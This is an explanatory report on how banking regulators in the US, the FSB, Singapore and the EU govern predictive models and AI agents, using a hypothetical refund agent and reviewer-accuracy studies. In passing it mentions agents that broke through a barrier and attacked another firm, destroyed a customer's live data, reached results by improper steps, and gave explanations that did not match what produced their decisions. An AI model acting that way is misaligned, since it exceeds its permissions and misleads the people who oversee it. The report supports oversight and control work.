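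The tests are still evidence about real harm, because Hugging Face and the other organisations were real and had not agreed to take part. The tests also show what the models can do when safeguards fail or someone removes them. An attacker who runs a downloaded model can avoid the supplier's safeguards entirely, so a test with the safeguards off may be a more realistic test of misuse.

The cases are most useful to a bank as a list of things to check. Replit's customer relied only on an instruction to protect his live data from the agent. OpenAI had a barrier, but the agents got through it, and the staff who saw early signs didn't tell others what those signs meant. A bank can look for these weaknesses in its own systems without knowing how common such failures are.

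### Are these failures easier to notice than a bad score?

People notice a missing database within minutes, but a biased score can go unnoticed for years because each decision looks normal on its own. It took about seven years for a regulator to rule against the Dutch benefits model's use of nationality, and the Apple Card complaint arose only because spouses could compare their credit limits. By contrast, OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July, and both companies knew the cause by 21 July.

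The agent failures in the public record were mostly easier to notice, but the record is biased towards such failures because incident lists include only events that somebody noticed. Suppose the refund agent wrongly rejects 3% of honest claims, mostly from customers whose delivery addresses are in an unusual format. Nothing crashes, each refusal comes with a polite explanation, and many customers don't pursue the 180 dollars. This is the Dutch problem on a smaller scale, and it would probably never appear in an incident database. Even the thousands of visible actions on the German wiki continued for weeks before the public heard of them.

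A predictive model's errors are usually easier to trace than an agent's, once someone looks for them. A lender can correct its model, rerun it on every stored application and list the people it should have approved. An agent may take different steps when it handles the same case again, so rerunning it won't reliably show what went wrong the first time. Someone at the lender has to read complete logs of the original run instead.

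Fixing a system does not always repair the harm. Lemkin had his data back within days, but many Dutch parents spent years in debt, which correcting a risk score could not undo. The banks Shinhan and Yegaram can close the gap the attacker used, but they can't get back the data taken from 65,000 customers.

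## How have rules written for predictive models been adapted to agents?

From 2011, the main rules for checking models at US banks were in SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. This definition fits credit scores well but is a poor fit for agents. In 2026, regulators replaced this guidance for predictive models and began to write separate guidance for agents.

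### What the older rules assume

SR 11-7 made model risk management a standard part of US banking. Banks keep a list of their models, have each one tested before use by people who didn't build it, and then keep comparing its results with what actually happens. The current guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), retains these practices. It uses the term "effective challenge" for criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get a model changed.

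To validate a credit score, the reviewers first check whether its design makes sense. They then compare predicted defaults with actual ones, both among borrowers the developers left out when building the model and among borrowers from a later period. If defaults rise well above the predictions, the bank adjusts the model or builds a new one.

This process can stop a bad model before it does any harm. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, gives an example in its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. A large international bank built a machine-learning model for its trading business and expected it to outperform the existing model. In testing, the new model didn't do so consistently, and its training data turned out not to represent the data it would receive in use,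 so the bank kept the old model.

Credit law adds a duty to give reasons. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must state its main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be specific, so saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. A scorecard makes specific reasons fairly easy to identify. Suppose the cut-off is 588 and an applicant scores 570. Compared with a typical applicant at the cut-off, she lost 20 points for a late payment and 12 for a short credit history, and gained 14 on other items. The lender can give the late payment and the short history as its reasons.

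A 2023 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a company to argue that it only supplies a score. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied information about them. SCHUFA argued that the decision was the lender's. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. EU data protection law allows such decisions only in certain circumstances and generally gives people the right to contest them and to have a human intervene. An agent that always followed a supplier's score would raise the same question of who had made the decision.

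### Where agents don't fit

Validation works best when the bank keeps using the model it tested. If validation takes eight weeks and a supplier changes its language model every six, the bank will never finish validating the version it is using. It helps that some suppliers let customers keep a fixed version for a time. But even with a fixed version, an agent can change when an employee edits its instructions, gives it a new tool or lets it save notes.

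The variation between an agent's runs is another obstacle. If an agent gets a certain kind of dispute right 90% of the time, a single test would probably show no failure. Twenty runs of the same dispute would have about an 88% chance of including at least one, so the bank has to repeat each test many times to find out how reliable the agent is.

Testing an agent also means checking how it reached its result. The FSB's draft notes that a predictive model's output is a number that a bank can compare with a target, whereas an agent can reach its goal by inappropriate steps. Suppose the refund agent settles 980 of 1,000 test disputes correctly, but in 50 of those it was right by luck because it never read the refund policy. Its success rate is 98% if only the outcome counts and 93% if it must also have read the policy. The agent could get those 50 disputes wrong as soon as the policy changes.

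As with a chatbot's letters, no later event may ever show whether an agent's decision was right. If the agent wrongly refuses a claim and the customer gives up, the bank's records show only a closed dispute. The FSB's draft suggests using subject experts as evaluators where there is no verified answer, which is reasonable but far more expensive than counting defaults.

Agents also make it harder to give reasons for a decision. According to the FSB's draft, explaining an agent's result means tracing its reasoning steps, tool calls and intermediate decisions. For a loan application, this record could show that the agent read the applicant's bank statements before refusing her, but not how much any entry affected the decision. The agent's own written explanation may not match what produced the refusal. A lender can avoid the problem by deciding with a scorecard and a cut-off, and using the agent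 only to collect documents and draft the letter.

### The April 2026 exclusion

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. It is meant mainly for banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. It covers traditional statistical models and AI, but in footnote 3 the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and say that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for them.

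The guidance also leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It covers the refund agent's fraud model, but not the language model that decides what to do with the fraud score, nor the line of code that blocks refunds above 500 dollars. Of the eight steps in the disputed payment, only the request for a fraud score involves a model the guidance covers.

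The guidance is not binding, even for the models it covers. The Federal Reserve states that supervisors won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, also withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

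There is a good case for excluding agents, because a document about quantitative estimates is little help with a system that writes letters and issues refunds. If examiners had applied it to agents anyway, banks might have spent months on validation that looked thorough but tested the wrong things. Banks would also have had to decide whether a meeting summariser was a "model", and they would probably have reached different answers.

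But the exclusion also removed guidance that suits agents. A list of systems in use, independent criticism and clear responsibility are as useful for agents as for credit-scoring models, probably more so. The April guidance also asks banks to consider models together when they rely on the same data, assumptions or methods. Many agents running on one foundation model raise the same problem, but the exclusion removed agents from the guidance just as banks were starting to use them. A narrower footnote could have exempted agents only from the usual validation methods.

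The practical effect of the gap is hard to judge. Banks still had to obey the law and manage their risks, and the guidance wouldn't have bound them even if it had included agents. But a risk team that wants to delay a popular product has a stronger case if it can cite official guidance that covers the product.

The OCC's April bulletin said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future", with particular attention to banks' use of generative and agentic AI. It is unclear whether they have.

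### The OCC's November framework

On 4 November, nearly seven months after the exclusion, the OCC published a framework for its examiners, the officials who inspect banks. The framework is about "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI, which Executive Order 14434 introduced in autumn 2026. The term is broader here than in Bostrom's book, where it meant a machine vastly more capable than people. The OCC's definition covers everything the government previously called artificial intelligence, along with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so it probably includes a card fraud detector from the 1990s.

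The framework is aimed at generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance still applies to the rest. The OCC sorts 16 components, such as privacy, testing and cybersecurity, into six pillars. Some components belong to more than one pillar. Applied to the refund agent, the pillars might look like this:

| Pillar | What examiners consider | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do | Refunds of disputed card payments up to 500 dollars |
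| Risk | What happens if it is wrong | A small loss per case, but the payment may be final |
| Control | What prevents bad actions | Payment only to the original card, and tests with injected instructions |
| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | A named manager, and staff who can pause it |
| Resilience | How the bank contains failures and recovers | A limit on refunds per hour, and employees who can take over |
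| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | Complete logs, repeated tests and an independent audit |

The OCC grades risk more by consequences, the agency a bank has transferred to the system, and human oversight than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Knight Capital's faulty server, which ran on fixed rules, supports this approach. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other factors that banks may consider, including reversibility, the scope of permissions and connections to other systems. These overlap with severity and blast radius in Nagaraj and Lee's expected-harm formula, but the OCC doesn't ask banks to multiply the factors together.

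The framework has four illustrative tiers. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), Tier 4, the lowest risk, covers tools under human control that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1, the most critical, covers systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances.

The refund agent's tier is unclear. It acts alone and moves customers' money, which suggests Tier 1, the critical tier. But the National Law Review describes that tier as covering uses with a high consumer or financial impact, and a wrong refund of $180 is a small loss. With the batch tool described earlier, the same agent could refund 5,000 accounts at once and would belong in Tier 1 on either reading. Two examiners could reasonably disagree about the version without the tool, because the OCC sets no scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier.

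Some of the suggestions directly address weaknesses in the older rules. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or if updates and prompts change its behaviour. Morrison Foerster notes that monitoring may need to cover rare events that could do serious harm as well as average performance. If a refund agent is right 99.9% of the time, someone monitoring only that average could miss that most of its errors came from one dishonest shop.

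The OCC also distinguishes an agent that stops working from one that keeps working but does the wrong thing. Banks have long planned for outages, and a crashed refund agent mostly causes delays. An agent that keeps issuing wrong refunds needs different measures, such as rate limits, an automatic shutoff, and a way to find and compensate affected customers. A bank that measured only whether the agent was running would get no warning of this failure.

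The framework isn't binding either. The OCC wrote it for examiners and doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) explains that departing from it is not in itself grounds for a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that a bank fix a problem. But existing law still applies, so if an agent misleads a customer about a fee or wrongly closes a money-laundering alert, the bank may have broken the law, just as it might if an employee had done so. Law firms therefore advise banks to read the framework closely, though they have a financial interest in giving that advice.

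The framework applies only to national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors published a separate AI examination framework in September, so examiners may ask different questions about similar agents at a national bank and a state bank.

### International guidance

The FSB published the final version of its 12 practices on 15 October. They cover governance, data, testing, human oversight, cybersecurity and suppliers, and apply to all kinds of AI. In the June draft, the FSB presented them as a menu rather than an international standard. Unlike the US agencies in April, it kept predictive models, language models and agents in one document and described how the work differs for each. This lets a bank whose agent calls a fraud model assess the two together under one set of practices.

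In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board suggested that firms could adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees", according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). It dropped the suggestion from the final version in October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the final version instead says firms should recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

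The comparison with employees had some practical value. A bank gives a new employee an identity, limited access and a manager, and removes the access when the employee leaves. It should do the same for an agent. But other personnel controls depend on human motives. An employee who wants to keep her job has a reason to follow the rules and to ask when an instruction seems odd, and her good record in one job is some evidence that she will behave well in the next. A bank can't assume any of this about an agent. Mistakes also spread differently, because agents can be copies of one another and employees are not. The FSB was right to drop the comparison, as long as banks keep the access controls.

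In the final version, the FSB also asks firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. According to InfoCom's Greek summary, *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the amount of oversight should depend on the importance and risk of the use and on the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability. The FSB said it strengthened the recommendations partly because of comments on its draft and firms' growing interest in agents.

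Singapore had already written a framework specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026. It is voluntary and applies to all industries. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions before deployment, make people accountable for it, use technical controls, and help users act responsibly. The advice about users suits an employee who delegates her own work to an agent, but it is much less useful for a bank's customer, who can't see the agent's permissions and, like the passenger in the Air Canada case, has little reason to doubt the answers she gets from the company's software.

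### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, unlike the guidance above. It classifies most systems by their use. A system that assesses a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, so its developer must meet requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. This spares banks these duties for a tool they must update constantly, but it also covers models whose false alarms can block honest customers' payments.

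The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released, without separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added these rules during the negotiations. Suppliers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Suppliers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

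Those duties for suppliers have applied since August 2025. The duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI built into certain regulated products take effect on 2 August 2028.

The Act has no separate category for agents, so what matters is again the use. An agent that decides on loans is high-risk because it assesses creditworthiness. The refund agent probably isn't, although it moves money without asking anyone. The US guidance and the EU Act therefore rank the same systems quite differently:

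| System | US guidance of April 2026 | OCC framework of November 2026 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | Covered | Mostly left to the April guidance | High-risk |
| Card fraud score | Covered | Mostly left to the April guidance | Not high-risk |
| Drafting assistant without customer data | Excluded | Probably the lowest tier | Not high-risk, but the model's supplier has duties |
| Refund agent | Only its fraud model is covered | One of the higher tiers | Probably not high-risk, but the model's supplier has duties |
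| Agent that approves loans | Only its credit model is covered | Probably the top tier | High-risk, and the model's supplier has duties |

The EU's approach has the advantage of certainty. A lender knows that its credit model is high-risk without estimating anything, and it can't lower the classification by arguing that an employee signs each refusal. The OCC's approach better reflects what a system can do, because the same model can move up a tier when a bank gives it a payment tool. That seems the better basis for choosing controls for an agent whose permissions change every few months. But it depends on banks and examiners judging consequences well, and an applicant can't enforce an examiner's judgement in court.

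### Does human approval work?

All of these documents rely on people to supervise AI. The OCC distinguishes "human-in-the-loop" oversight, where a person approves an action before it happens, from "human-on-the-loop" oversight, where a person monitors the system and can intervene. The FSB's draft lists six forms of oversight, including an off-switch and a way for customers to appeal. Singapore's framework calls for human approval at important points, and the EU Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The OCC used AI to help write its framework, and notes that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

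The volume of agents' work limits how much of it people can approve. Suppose a bank's agents handle 10,000 disputes a day in eight steps each, and an employee needs 20 seconds to check a step. Approving every step would take 444 hours a day, or about 56 full-time employees. Approving only the refunds, one per dispute, would take seven employees. If 3% of refunds are above 500 dollars, approving only those would take less than two hours a day. This is why the FSB's triggers matter, and why a bank will be tempted to set them high.

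The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the FSB's draft describes agents taking hundreds of intermediate steps, any of which could go wrong, and that another AI agent may have to help monitor them. People would set the limits and respond to alerts. The monitoring would work less well if the monitor made the same mistakes as the agent.

Approval also fails when reviewers have enough time but miss the error, because people are bad at spotting rare problems. In 2005, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An employee who approves an agent's refunds will also see few errors if the agent is good,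 so as the agent becomes more accurate, reviewers may miss a larger share of its errors.

Letting people correct their previous answer may recover some of these misses. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that this largely eliminated the effect in a similar task, which suggests that many errors came from responding too quickly. A bank could hold each approved refund for a minute so that the employee can reverse the approval. But judging a refund is different from searching an image, so the bank would need to test whether the delay helps.

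Reviewers also tend to follow a machine's suggestion. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced group classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

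Neither experiment involved agents, but in Anthropic's test of coding agents, the testers let most of the dangerous commands through. The three results come from different tasks, so a bank can't use them to estimate what share of refund errors its reviewers would catch. But they are consistent enough that a bank shouldn't assume its reviewers catch most errors until it has tested them.

The newer guidance treats weak review as a problem. According to the National Law Review, the OCC's framework recognises that reviewers may need expertise, information, time and the authority to reject an action, and that high volumes of approvals can undermine oversight. The FSB's draft recommends rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions and checking whether they oversee effectively. Crowell & Moring adds that a bank may need records of approvals and interventions to show that its oversight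 is real.

Approval records alone are weak evidence that reviewers catch errors. If reviewers approve 97% of refunds, they may have caught every wrong one, or they may be approving everything that looks normal. A bank can find out by planting refunds it knows are wrong, just as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans. If reviewers stop 60 of 100 planted refunds, the bank can estimate that they catch between 50% and 70% of errors of that kind.

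The bank could then use that estimate to set the approval trigger. In the earlier example of 5,000-dollar payments with a 1% error rate, reviewers who catch 60% of the errors would reduce the average loss from 50 dollars per payment to 20, which may be acceptable. For 500,000-dollar payments with the same error rate, the average loss after review would still be 2,000 dollars per payment, and the bank would need a second independent check or a rule that stops the agent from sending such payments.
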